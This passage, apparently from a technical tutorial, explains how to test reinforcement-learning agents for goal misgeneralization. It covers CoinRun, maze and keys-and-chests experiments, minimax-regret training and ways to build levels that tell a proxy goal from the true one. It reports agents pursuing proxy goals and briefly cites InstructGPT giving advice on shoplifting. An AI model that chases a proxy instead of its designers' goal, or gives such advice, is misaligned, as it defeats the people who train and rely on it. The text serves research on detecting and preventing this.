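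In the CoinRun experiment, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. For the test, the researchers put it in a random place that the agent could reach, and measured how often the agent missed the coin and went on to the end of the level. The agent generally ran past the coin while still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes a similar change in a maze game. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training and in a random place during the test, and the agent kept going to the corner.

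In a second maze experiment, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a different place each time, so it could not rely on position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its old target. It chose the yellow gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), leaving out cases where it had to pass through the red line to get to the gem. Occasionally it got stuck in a corner. The standard error is about 3 points, so the preference for colour is clear. Whether this preference is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, because training rewarded the agent for reaching an object that was both yellow and a line. Langosco and colleagues therefore call it goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the designer meant the agent to collect lines.

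This preference for colour does not hold in general. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, some with a second target after the first. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object, if either, the agent reached first within 200 steps. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. A test with one gem and one line is therefore weak evidence about what agents will prefer in other mazes.

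Brown and Young also checked whether the choices were consistent enough to describe as preferences. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, fitted the scores to three quarters of the data, and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73 percent of the time, and an agent that moved erratically in unfamiliar mazes would not be this predictable.

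Langosco and colleagues' last game is a maze with keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen. The agent had never received a reward for picking up a key, but keys were so scarce in training that collecting them nearly always helped.

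The average return was much lower in the levels with many keys, but an agent that had got lost could also have scored poorly. The evidence for a wrong goal comes from the agent's key collecting. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used its own version of the game and recorded the average number of keys the agent carried. The test levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably putting too much weight on collecting them.

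### Counting how episodes end

In a game like CoinRun, a tester can distinguish an incompetent agent from one pursuing the wrong goal by sorting episodes according to how they end. Suppose two agents each collect the coin in 40 of 100 test levels.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Collected the coin | 40 | 40 |
| Reached the end without the coin | 52 | 8 |
| Died | 5 | 37 |
| Got stuck | 3 | 15 |

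Agent A usually fails by running to the end of the level without the coin, and agent B usually fails by dying. The tester also needs to count each type of failure in the original levels, where the coin is in its usual place. If agent B dies in 37 of 100 of those levels too, moving the coin did not cause the deaths.

Langosco and colleagues used part of this method. They counted how often agents died or got stuck on levels like those used in training, and how often agents reached the end without the coin on the changed levels. These rates give only part of the results for each set of levels and leave out, for example, how often the agents died after the coin moved. Anyone repeating the experiment should count all four outcomes in both settings.

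For tasks without such clear endings, a tester can calculate the return an agent would have earned under a reward function for the proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this without using the proxy reward in training. It also checks the agents' performance on levels where the two goals do not conflict. If an agent does well on those levels, but earns a low true return and a high proxy return on levels where the goals conflict, it is probably capable and pursuing the proxy.

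### Allowing for accidental success

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so a tester needs to know how often this happens by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated the rate by measuring how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. This is a good baseline because the agent keeps its skill at avoiding obstacles and loses only the information about the coin. Agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed a visible coin less often than this baseline predicted, so the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat, even though they usually ran past it.

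*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Each agent was tested for 1,000 episodes, and the results were averaged over ten training seeds. When the coin was moved, the agents earned nearly the same reward whether it was visible or invisible, which suggests that almost all of the agents' successes were accidental.

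A weak baseline can make accidental success look like pursuit of the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained an agent in the same way as Langosco and colleagues and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. Their baseline, a program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down, collected the coin 55.50 percent of the time. If the baseline also ran on 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so chance cannot explain the 3.63-point gap.

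The simple program cannot dodge monsters, however. The trained agent may have collected more coins only because it survived longer and so passed more of them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore looked at what it did after passing a coin. It carried on to the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin still visible behind it. (Episodes like this can last until the step limit, which also affects comparisons of episode length.)

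A rough calculation shows how little the gap could mean even without this check. Let s be the agent's success rate and a the accidental rate. Suppose that in a fraction q of levels the agent goes for the coin and always gets it, and in the rest it takes no account of the coin. Then

s = q + (1 − q)a, so q = (s − a)/(1 − a)

With s = 0.5913 and a = 0.555, q is about 0.08, so on these assumptions the agent pursued the coin in at most about 8 percent of levels. The share is lower if the agent's survival skills explain part of the gap.

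The paper mainly presents a method called ACE, which also learns from unrewarded experience in the changed levels. ACE produced two possible reward functions, and a person chose the right one by comparing two images. The resulting agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, which gives a q of about 0.36. It also turned back for a coin in the same situation where the standard agent stayed at the wall, which is more direct evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

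Counting outcomes can make a wrong goal look like a lack of capability. In another level described by Armstrong and colleagues, the standard agent stayed on the left and did not approach a group of monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin near them. Touching the coin ends the level, so an agent pursuing the coin doesn't need to get past the monsters, but an agent heading for the far end does. An outcome count would record the standard agent as stuck, although its goal may have caused the problem. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes a similar point about real-world settings, where a wrong goal may often lead to capability failure and the two are hard to tell apart. Testers should therefore check a sample of the episodes where the agent got stuck before classifying them as capability failures.

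### Telling one proxy goal from another

Running past the coin to the end of the level fits at least two proxy goals, moving right and going to the end wall, which lead to the same outcome in an ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable. An agent pursuing the wall should stop there or come back to it after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. If the true rate of this behavior were below about 97 percent, the chance of seeing it in all 114 cases would be less than 5 percent.

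The same experiment shows that an agent's internal value estimates can mislead a tester about its goal. PPO trains two connected parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the actor kept going even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall. A tester who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was the wall.

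### Adding variety to the training levels

A tester can also vary how reliably the proxy predicts reward in training and see whether the failure goes away. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, placing the coin randomly in a different share of the training levels for each. When that share was just 2 percent, or about 2,000 levels in a training set of 100,000, the agents were much less likely to run to the end without getting the coin. Larger shares reduced the failure further. These agents had the same type of network and learning algorithm, so the original failure was not due to a limit on what such a network can learn.

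The 2 percent result tests a remedy rather than behaviour in a wholly new setting, because the agents' training included some levels of the same kind as the test levels. Shah and colleagues' replication is more informative about behaviour in new settings. They placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20 percent of each training level, and the agents then reliably collected it anywhere in a test level, including in positions that never occurred in training.

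In the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions performed better with randomly placed cheese, but agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One difference from the 2 percent CoinRun experiment is that some of its training levels had coins far from the usual place, while cheese within a small region is always close to the corner.

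### A competent agent that scores worse than random

Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, the agent must act in a goal-directed way while earning a low reward. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of achieving the true goal in the test setting. They count an agent as capable of a task if it could learn to do the task well with little further training compared with learning it from scratch. They attribute a goal to an agent if it behaves in a way that accomplishes the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally.

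Their main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world with obstacles and five coloured spheres. It gets a reward for visiting the spheres in a certain order, which changes each episode, and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. Its observations include its past reward. In training, a second program often accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent learned to follow it.

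In the test, the researchers replaced this guide with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it and was penalized repeatedly. Its average score over 100 test worlds was far below that of a random policy. An agent that stands still or moves aimlessly in this world usually scores 0 or 1, so an agent needs skill to score as low as this one did.

They compared this with flipping the agent's view upside down, which did cause a capability failure. The agent got stuck near the top of the map. Both changes lowered the score, so the score alone can't distinguish the two failures, but the agent's path can. The anti-expert test is good evidence that the agent could still navigate and imitate, but less direct evidence that it could have found the right order by itself, which Shah and colleagues' own definition requires.

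Their other examples differ in how clearly they separate goal from capability:

- In Monster Gridworld, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. The researchers trained some agents in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested them for 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, these agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained for 100 or 200 steps did not, so an agent could learn to do better in the longer episodes. The agents trained for 25 steps still gathered some apples, so they were partway between the two goals.
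- In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns a reward for each tree it chops, and trees grow back more slowly when few remain. A single agent that learned continuously became good at chopping and cut down nearly every tree. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. This may be a wrong goal (chopping as fast as possible), but the agent may simply not yet have learned how regrowth works.
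- The researchers showed Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions with two unknown values. In each example, the computer asked for both values before answering. When an expression had no unknowns, the model still asked a needless question, such as "What's 6?", and then gave the answer.
- InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The raters had been told to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have rewarded such an answer. If so, the model was doing what its training paid for. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

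The InstructGPT case shows that a tester must know what reward the reward function would assign in the test setting. In a game, the program can calculate that reward, but when the reward depends on human raters, the tester has to find out whether they would have preferred a refusal.

Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization. The examples show that it can happen but are poor evidence of how often it does.

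### Testing for goal-directed behaviour in general

All these tests depend on the tester guessing what the proxy goal might be. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition avoids a single guess by using a method called agents and devices. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. On the agent explanation, the program acts so as to achieve some goal R. On the device explanation, it follows a fixed rule d that links observations to actions without any goal. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is an average over many goals or rules:

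p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the weight given to each goal or rule before seeing the trajectory. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) in the changed environment.

The researchers tried this in a 20-by-20 gridworld. Each possible goal was to reach a particular square, and all goals had equal weight. An agent moved towards its square but made some random moves, and the calculation averaged over every possible rate of random moves. A device responded only to the type of square in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal), also with some random moves. The trajectories came from four scripted behaviours, not trained networks. A smaller −log p means the explanation fits better.

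| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from a new start until it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the difference of 15.9 means that the trajectory is e^15.9, or about eight million, times as probable under the agent explanation. In the third row, the device explanation is favoured by about 14 to 1. The method therefore separates the wrong goal from the capability failure. It gives the same probability to the second and fourth behaviours, so the tester also needs the reward to tell a wrong goal from the right one. To find out which goal fits best, the tester can update the weights with

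η(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η(R)

This calculation does not scale to a game like CoinRun. The gridworld has at most 400 squares, so the program can go through every goal. CoinRun has no comparable list, because an agent might pursue the coin, the wall, rightward movement or some combination, and the tester would have to choose a weight for each. The calculation also needs the probability of every trajectory under each goal. A tester could estimate these probabilities by training a new agent for each possible goal, but Langosco and colleagues consider that intractable. They add that some systems, such as groups of agents, don't fit naturally into either category.

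*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a related approach that can start from one stated goal, so the tester has to propose a plausible goal but doesn't have to list every one. It models behaviour at every level of competence at that goal and finds the model that best predicts the policy's actions. The measure is meant to capture how likely it is that the policy's performance on the goal is accidental.

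### Can behaviour separate a goal from competence?

A more fundamental objection to all these methods is that the same behavior can fit different goals. When an agent runs past the coin, we might say that it competently pursues the end of the level, or that it pursues the coin but has some defect that makes it miss.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this objection. They describe a decision-maker as a reward function R combined with a planner p, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner such that

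p(R) = π

The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such strange planners, because some of the simplest explanations are the strange ones. One combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero everywhere. Another uses a reward function that gives 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which the agent has the reverse goal and always does the reverse of what would achieve it.

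More test levels would not solve this problem, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy. If behaviour cannot be uniquely divided into goal and competence, it might seem better to use a single measure of how well an agent copes with change than to distinguish two kinds of failure.

The theorem rules out inferring a goal from behaviour without further assumptions, but testers can usually justify some. They know the reward function and the training levels, and they can change the environment in ways that an ordinary observer cannot. In some systems they can even read the goal. For example, a robot might plan its route by searching for the path that scores highest under a function its designers wrote. If the search is too weak to find a good path in a new room, the robot has a capability failure, but an observer who assumed that the search was perfect would infer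 a different goal from the one the designers wrote.

Nobody can read a CoinRun agent's goal in this way, but experiments can make some explanations much less plausible. An agent that avoids every enemy on its way to the end of the level is not generally incompetent, assuming its skill at running and jumping does not depend on where the coin is. If it collects visible and invisible coins equally often, it is unlikely to be trying to reach the coin and missing.

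These tests don't rule out the possibility that the agent learned to recognise a coin only when it is next to the end wall, in which case its failure is partly one of perception. To help test this explanation, a tester could continue training the agent with coins in random places and measure how quickly it learns to collect them. A suitable comparison is an agent trained to reach the end of levels that contain no coins, because the original would learn faster than an untrained agent merely by knowing how to run and jump. If the original learns much faster than the comparison agent, it probably already had some useful ability to recognise coins. If the two learn at the same speed, the original may have had little ability to recognise coins away from the wall.

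## How can levels be built on which two goals lead to different behaviour?

To check whether an agent has learned the wrong goal, a tester needs levels where the true goal and the proxy goal call for different actions. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually produces such a level, but not always, and a tester who generates thousands of levels cannot inspect each one by eye. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues define which levels can distinguish two goals and which cannot, and build generators for both kinds. They then measure how common the distinguishing levels must be in training before an agent learns the true goal.

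### A definition based on the best policies

Take a single level c and two reward functions, one for the true goal and one for the proxy. Write V_true(π, c) and V_proxy(π, c) for the expected discounted return of policy π in that level under each of them. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

argmax_π V_proxy(π, c) ⊆ argmax_π V_true(π, c)

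Training in such a level never discourages the proxy, because an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also collects the full true reward.

The level is distinguishing, with margin d, if at least one policy π that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than d:

V_true(π, c) < max_π′ V_true(π′, c) − d

With d = 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger d, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy there loses some reward, but less than d.

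A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy scores badly at the true goal, even if other such policies score well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses stricter conditions. Two goals are ambiguous in training only if they have exactly the same optimal policies there, and they diverge substantially only if, in some new setting, every policy that is optimal for the proxy does very badly at the true goal. The stricter condition for divergence is more useful in a test, because an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly is then certain to score badly at the true goal.

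### Four small mazes

In the mazes below, M is the mouse, C the cheese, # a wall and a dot an empty square. The true goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The proxy goal gives a reward of 1 for the first visit to the top left corner.

```
Maze 1     Maze 2     Maze 3     Maze 4

C . .      . . .      . C M      . . .
. # .      . # .      # # #      . # #
. . M      M . C      # # #      M # C
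```

Maze 1 is non-distinguishing. Any shortest route to the corner is also a shortest route to the cheese.

Maze 2 is distinguishing because a mouse can walk to the corner in two steps and stay there until time runs out, which is optimal under the proxy goal but earns nothing under the true goal. However, the maze fails the stricter condition, because a mouse that visits the corner and then walks on to the cheese is also optimal under the proxy goal. This mouse reaches the cheese in six steps instead of two, but with a discount factor of 0.999 the delay lowers its return under the true goal by only about 0.004.

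Maze 3 meets the definition of a distinguishing level, but it cannot be used to detect a mouse that heads for the corner. The only way to the corner leads through the cheese, and collecting the cheese ends the episode, so no policy can earn the proxy reward. All policies are therefore equally good by the proxy, including one that stands still and gets no cheese. But a mouse that tries to reach the corner will run into the cheese and pass the test.

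Maze 4 is non-distinguishing even though the cheese is far from the corner. Walls cut the cheese off, so every policy earns zero under the true goal, and a mouse that goes to the corner loses nothing. A tester who classified levels only by the cheese's position would wrongly label this one distinguishing.

Mazes 2 and 3 show that a tester should check more than the formal class of a level. For example, the tester can write two scripted policies and run both on every candidate level. One policy takes the shortest route to the cheese, and the other takes the shortest route to the corner and stays there. The levels most likely to expose a corner-seeking agent are those where only the first policy gets the cheese.

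### Two generators and a mixture

A proxy-distinguishing shift is a change in the level distribution that makes distinguishing levels more common. These levels have probability α in training and a higher probability β in deployment. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent then rarely meets a level where the proxy fails during training but often meets one in deployment.

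Abdel Sadek and colleagues produce such shifts with two generators per environment. If p_same generates levels on which the goals agree and p_diff generates levels on which they differ, the training distribution is

p_α = (1 − α) p_same + α p_diff

and the test distribution is p_diff alone. A single number thus controls how much evidence against the proxy the agent meets in training. Langosco and colleagues' original maze experiments correspond to α = 0. When α is above zero, the test levels are not new in kind, since training could have produced any of them, but the test is still OOD because they are far more common in it.

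The three environments are gridworld versions of Langosco and colleagues' mazes. Each is 13 squares by 13, and the generators give each square a 25 percent chance of being a wall. Episodes last at most 128 steps.

| Environment | Proxy goal | Levels where the goals agree | Levels where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese on any free square |
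| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish on one square | Cheese and dish placed independently |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Cheese on a Dish, touching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first gets no cheese. The level meets the stricter condition whenever the mouse can reach both objects separately. In Cheese in the Corner, reaching the corner doesn't end the episode, so a mouse could go there first and still collect nearly the full reward. A high score in this level therefore doesn't prove that the mouse went straight to the cheese, but the tester can check by counting its steps. A low score means that the mouse stayed near the corner or wandered.

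The agents see the maze as a stack of yes-or-no grids, called channels, instead of coloured pixels. One channel marks the walls, another the mouse and another the cheese, but six identical channels mark the dish. With only one dish channel, the cheese and the dish would be interchangeable to the agent when they always share a square. The extra channels push the agent towards the dish, which makes the failure clearer. In an appendix, the researchers varied the number of dish channels. With only one, agents mostly learned to go for the cheese even when distinguishing levels were rare, and with more, ordinary training failed much more often. The experiment is therefore good for comparing training methods, but the point at which ordinary training fails depends partly on how many channels the designers gave the dish.

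Keys and Chests keeps the total number of objects at 13, and a mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level. The episode ends when the mouse has opened as many chests as the keys and chests allow. Switching from one kind of level to the other still changes two things at once, since keys become common and chests become rare. A low score might partly reflect the longer search for a chest, so it matters that the researchers also counted the keys the mouse was carrying.

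The open-source library *jaxgmg* provides environments of this kind for studying goal misgeneralization. It includes a maze generator and lets a person play the levels, though its developers describe it as unfinished research code.

### Why a rare failure can survive training

The paper's first theorem shows how an agent can finish training successfully with the wrong goal. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training finds a policy whose mean return is within some tolerance ε of the best possible. If α is at most ε, some policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment but falls short of the best true return there by more than βd.

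Suppose that a perfect mouse earns about 1 in every level, that 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing, and that training stops within 0.02 of the best mean return. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there earns 1 in 99 percent of the levels and 0 in the rest. Its mean return is 0.99, which is close enough to the best for training to stop with this mouse. If 95 percent of the deployment levels are distinguishing, its mean return there is about 0.05.

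In the proof, a policy that is optimal for the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels. It loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, and these levels make up a share α of training, so its training loss is at most α. In deployment, distinguishing levels make up a share β, and the policy can lose more than d on each of them.

The theorem shows only that such a policy exists and would count as near-optimal. Whether training finds this policy or one that pursues the cheese depends on which the network and the learning algorithm favour, as the experiment with the dish channels shows. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe once α exceeds ε. It allows for the worst case, in which the agent loses everything on a distinguishing level, but a milder habit can survive at a higher α. For example, a mouse that always visits the corner before fetching the cheese might take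 20 extra steps, which reduces its return by about 0.02 when the discount factor is 0.999. With a tolerance of 0.02, that habit could survive even if every training level were distinguishing.

ε represents the limited effort put into any real training process. A designer usually can't measure it from a training run, because that would require knowing the best possible mean return.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

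One remedy is to stop averaging over a fixed distribution. Regret in a level is the best achievable return there minus the return the agent got. Imagine a second program, the adversary, that looks for the level distribution on which the current agent has the most regret, while the agent trains to make even that largest regret small. This objective is called minimax regret:

min_π max_p E_{c∼p}[ max_π′ V_true(π′, c) − V_true(π, c) ]

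A mouse that sits in the corner has a regret of nearly 1 in a level like Maze 2. This regret has little effect on ordinary training if such levels are rare, but the adversary can choose them at any frequency.

The second theorem states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its true return is within ε of the best possible under any deployment distribution over the same space of levels. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every distribution, including the one used in deployment. Nobody needs to know what the proxy is, but the adversary must be able to produce the distinguishing levels, and the reward function must be correct in them.

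This guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything that determines the right action, because no policy can then remove all regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) that the adversary may then choose only levels where regret cannot be reduced. Learning stagnates, even though the agent could still improve in other levels.

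An adversary that selected levels for low returns instead of high regret would do worse, because it could choose mazes that no policy can solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes made up around 80 percent of the adversary's stored levels for most values of α. The resulting agents did poorly even on levels with the cheese in the corner. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so keeping it does not help an adversary that maximises regret. PAIRED, an early regret-based method, compares the returns of two agents. *SPADE* (2026) describes its adversary as generating levels on which one agent does much better than the other, which rules out levels that neither can solve.

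The main experiments compared ordinary training, which draws new levels from p_α throughout, with two practical approximations to minimax regret:

- Robust prioritized level replay, or PLR⊥, stores 4,096 levels. It repeatedly draws new levels from p_α, estimates the agent's regret on them and keeps those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on stored levels. PLR⊥ can repeat a distinguishing level once it has found one but cannot create any.
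- ACCEL also makes altered copies of stored levels, by adding or removing walls or moving objects. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one by the researchers' approximate classification. Once ACCEL found one distinguishing level, however, it could fill the store with variations on it.

Both methods need an estimate of the best achievable return. The researchers used either the highest return any version of the agent had achieved on the level or the exact value from a path-finding program. Using the exact value shows how well the methods could work with better estimates, but it is not available for most tasks.

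### How many distinguishing levels are enough?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with α set to 0, 1, and values from 0.00001 to 0.1. Training lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese environments and 400 million in Keys and Chests. They tested each agent for 512 steps on each of 256 levels from p_diff and averaged the results over several training seeds.

With ordinary training, agents in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests pursued the proxy goal unless at least about 10 percent of the training levels were distinguishing, meaning that the two goals led to different behaviour. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on levels where the goals agreed and earned a high proxy return where they differed, so they did not fail from a general lack of skill.

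Even when only one per cent of training levels are distinguishing, an agent can see many of them. In the cheese environments, 256 copies of the game ran for 128 steps in each training cycle. If every copy received a new level each cycle, an agent saw about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps. With α = 0.01, about 16,000 of those were distinguishing, which was not enough for ordinary training in Cheese in the Corner.

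Regret-based training usually did better. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the true goal when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some needed fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three environments at every positive α, including 0.00001. PLR⊥ with estimated regret was the least robust of these methods overall. In nearly all cases, the adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than p_α would have produced them.

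The exception was ACCEL with estimated regret, which did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely opens all three by luck, so the highest recorded return is too low and the level appears to have little regret left. ACCEL then copies the wrong levels. Work on better estimates continues, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

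At α = 0, PLR⊥ and the main version of ACCEL had no distinguishing levels to find. Another version of ACCEL, which could move the cheese anywhere when it edited a level, prevented the failure even at α = 0. This is a useful result about training, but it changes what the test measures, because the agent had trained on many levels of the kind that the tester reserved for p_diff. With any adaptive method, the generator's settings no longer describe the levels the agent trained on, so a tester should log those levels and use the log to decide which test is ID and which is OOD.

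### Longer training as an alternative

Regret-based methods took about twice as long to run in the cheese environments, because the agent must play extra episodes to estimate regret. The researchers gave each method the same number of training steps, but ordinary training might have caught up if it had run for as long.

They trained agents for longer in Cheese on a Dish, with three training seeds per setting, running ordinary training to 1.5 billion steps and regret-based training to 500 million. When 0.1 percent of levels were distinguishing, ordinary training gradually stopped producing dish-seeking agents after the first 200 million steps. Longer training helped less when that share was smaller. Even at 1.5 billion steps, ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods had achieved by 200 million, so extra computing time alone does not explain their advantage.

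The improvement at 0.1 percent agrees with the first theorem, because more training should lower ε until it drops below α. It also fits the simpler explanation that an agent must encounter a certain number of distinguishing levels, which longer training provides. The experiment cannot tell these two explanations apart, and it covers only the environment in which ordinary training already had the lowest threshold.

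The result means that an agent's apparent goal in a paired test can depend on when training stopped. Two agents with the same α and the same ID score may behave differently on p_diff if one trained for longer. A tester comparing training methods should therefore test saved copies of each agent from several points in training.

### Why 2 percent was enough in CoinRun

In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. The corresponding threshold in Cheese in the Corner was about 10 percent. The two results are compatible because the studies used different games, observations and measures of failure. Langosco and colleagues also did not test any share between 0 and 2 percent, so the CoinRun threshold could be lower than 2 percent.

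These results don't establish a share of distinguishing levels that is safe in every environment. The threshold varied about tenfold between gridworlds, even with the same network and learning algorithm, and in Cheese on a Dish it moved when the researchers changed only the number of channels. To find the share a new environment needs, a designer has to train agents there with a range of shares.

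The kind of variety also matters. In a further experiment with Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese within a square region around the corner in the distinguishing training levels, and anywhere in the test levels. Ordinary training gave low scores for every size of region. Regret-based methods chose the distinguishing levels more often and in some cases learned the true goal. Langosco and colleagues had found that larger regions helped ordinary training, but they placed the cheese at random within the region in every training level, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues did so in only a share α of them.

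### Mapping success by cheese position

When an agent has trained with its reward only in the southern quadrant, for example, an average over 256 levels doesn't show where it fails. The researchers therefore fixed the wall layout and the mouse's starting square, and made one level for each of the 122 squares where the cheese could go. They ran each trained agent for 512 steps in every level and coloured each square of the maze by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

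This is a clean paired design because only the cheese moves from one level to the next. The maps showed that the agent could generally find the cheese on a larger part of the grid as α rose or the training method became more advanced. Some maps also had blind spots, isolated positions where the agent failed.

Some successes on such a map may be accidental, especially in a strip between the starting square and the corner. The tester can mark the route the mouse takes when the cheese is unreachable and treat successes on squares along it separately.

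Each map also covers only one agent, trained with the first of eight seeds, in one maze. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that about 1 in 500 agents trained on a similar maze task learned to solve it in an unusual way. A map from one seed will seldom show such an outlier, but a tester who sees an odd map cannot tell from it alone whether the training method or that run caused it. Repeating the map for all eight seeds and several wall layouts would help to answer this, and would also show whether a blind spot is due to its place in the grid or to one arrangement of walls.

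### Guessing the proxy

Researchers can use regret-based training without identifying the proxy goal, but they must identify it to design the test levels. If they guess wrong, the levels may distinguish between the wrong pair of goals.

Suppose a mouse trained on Cheese on a Dish has learned to go to whichever object is nearer. In training, the two objects always shared a square, so this rule worked perfectly. In the test levels, the cheese is nearer about half the time, so the mouse scores about 0.5. A tester who has considered only the dish as an alternative goal would probably conclude that the mouse has half learned to want cheese. The tester could discover the actual rule by sorting the test levels by which object is nearer, but would have to think of that rule first.

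Brown and Young reduced this dependence on a single guess by testing agents on every pair from a list of objects. They also found that when they trained an agent to reach one object and then retrained it to reach another, features of the first object often continued to attract it, even if those features played no part in the second task. A tester who looks for possible proxies only in the final stage of training would miss these. Brown and Young's method for predicting an agent's choices from its training history, called latent policy gradients, could suggest candidates, but it works from a list of features such as shape and colour, so it would miss a proxy that involves something else, such as distance.

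### Impure generators

The generators also sort levels only approximately. In Cheese in the Corner, p_diff puts the cheese in the corner by chance in 1 of 169 levels, or 0.6 percent, and walls it off from the mouse in about 7 percent. That leaves about 92 percent of its levels distinguishing, so a nominal α of 10 percent is really about 9.2 percent, and β is about 0.92 instead of 1. These errors are small compared with the tenfold steps of the sweep.

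Errors in p_same matter more. In the two cheese environments, p_same contains no levels that distinguish the goals, since even a maze with the corner walled off gives no reward for preferring cheese. In Keys and Chests, the researchers classified levels only by the number of keys and chests, and they acknowledge that some layouts with 3 keys and 10 chests penalise a mouse that puts too much weight on keys. If 1 in 1,000 such levels did this, then at a nominal α of 0.00001 the agent would meet accidental distinguishing levels about 100 times as often as intended ones. The lowest α values in that environment may therefore understate how often the agent met distinguishing levels.

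In simple mazes, a tester can avoid most of these problems by checking each level with a path-finding program before using it. The program can discard levels where the cheese is unreachable, where it lies in the corner, or where the way to the corner leads through the cheese, as in Maze 3. Filtering slightly changes the distribution of walls because it removes the most cluttered mazes, so the tester should apply the same reachability rule to both generators.

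## How should episode length and timeouts be set and compared?

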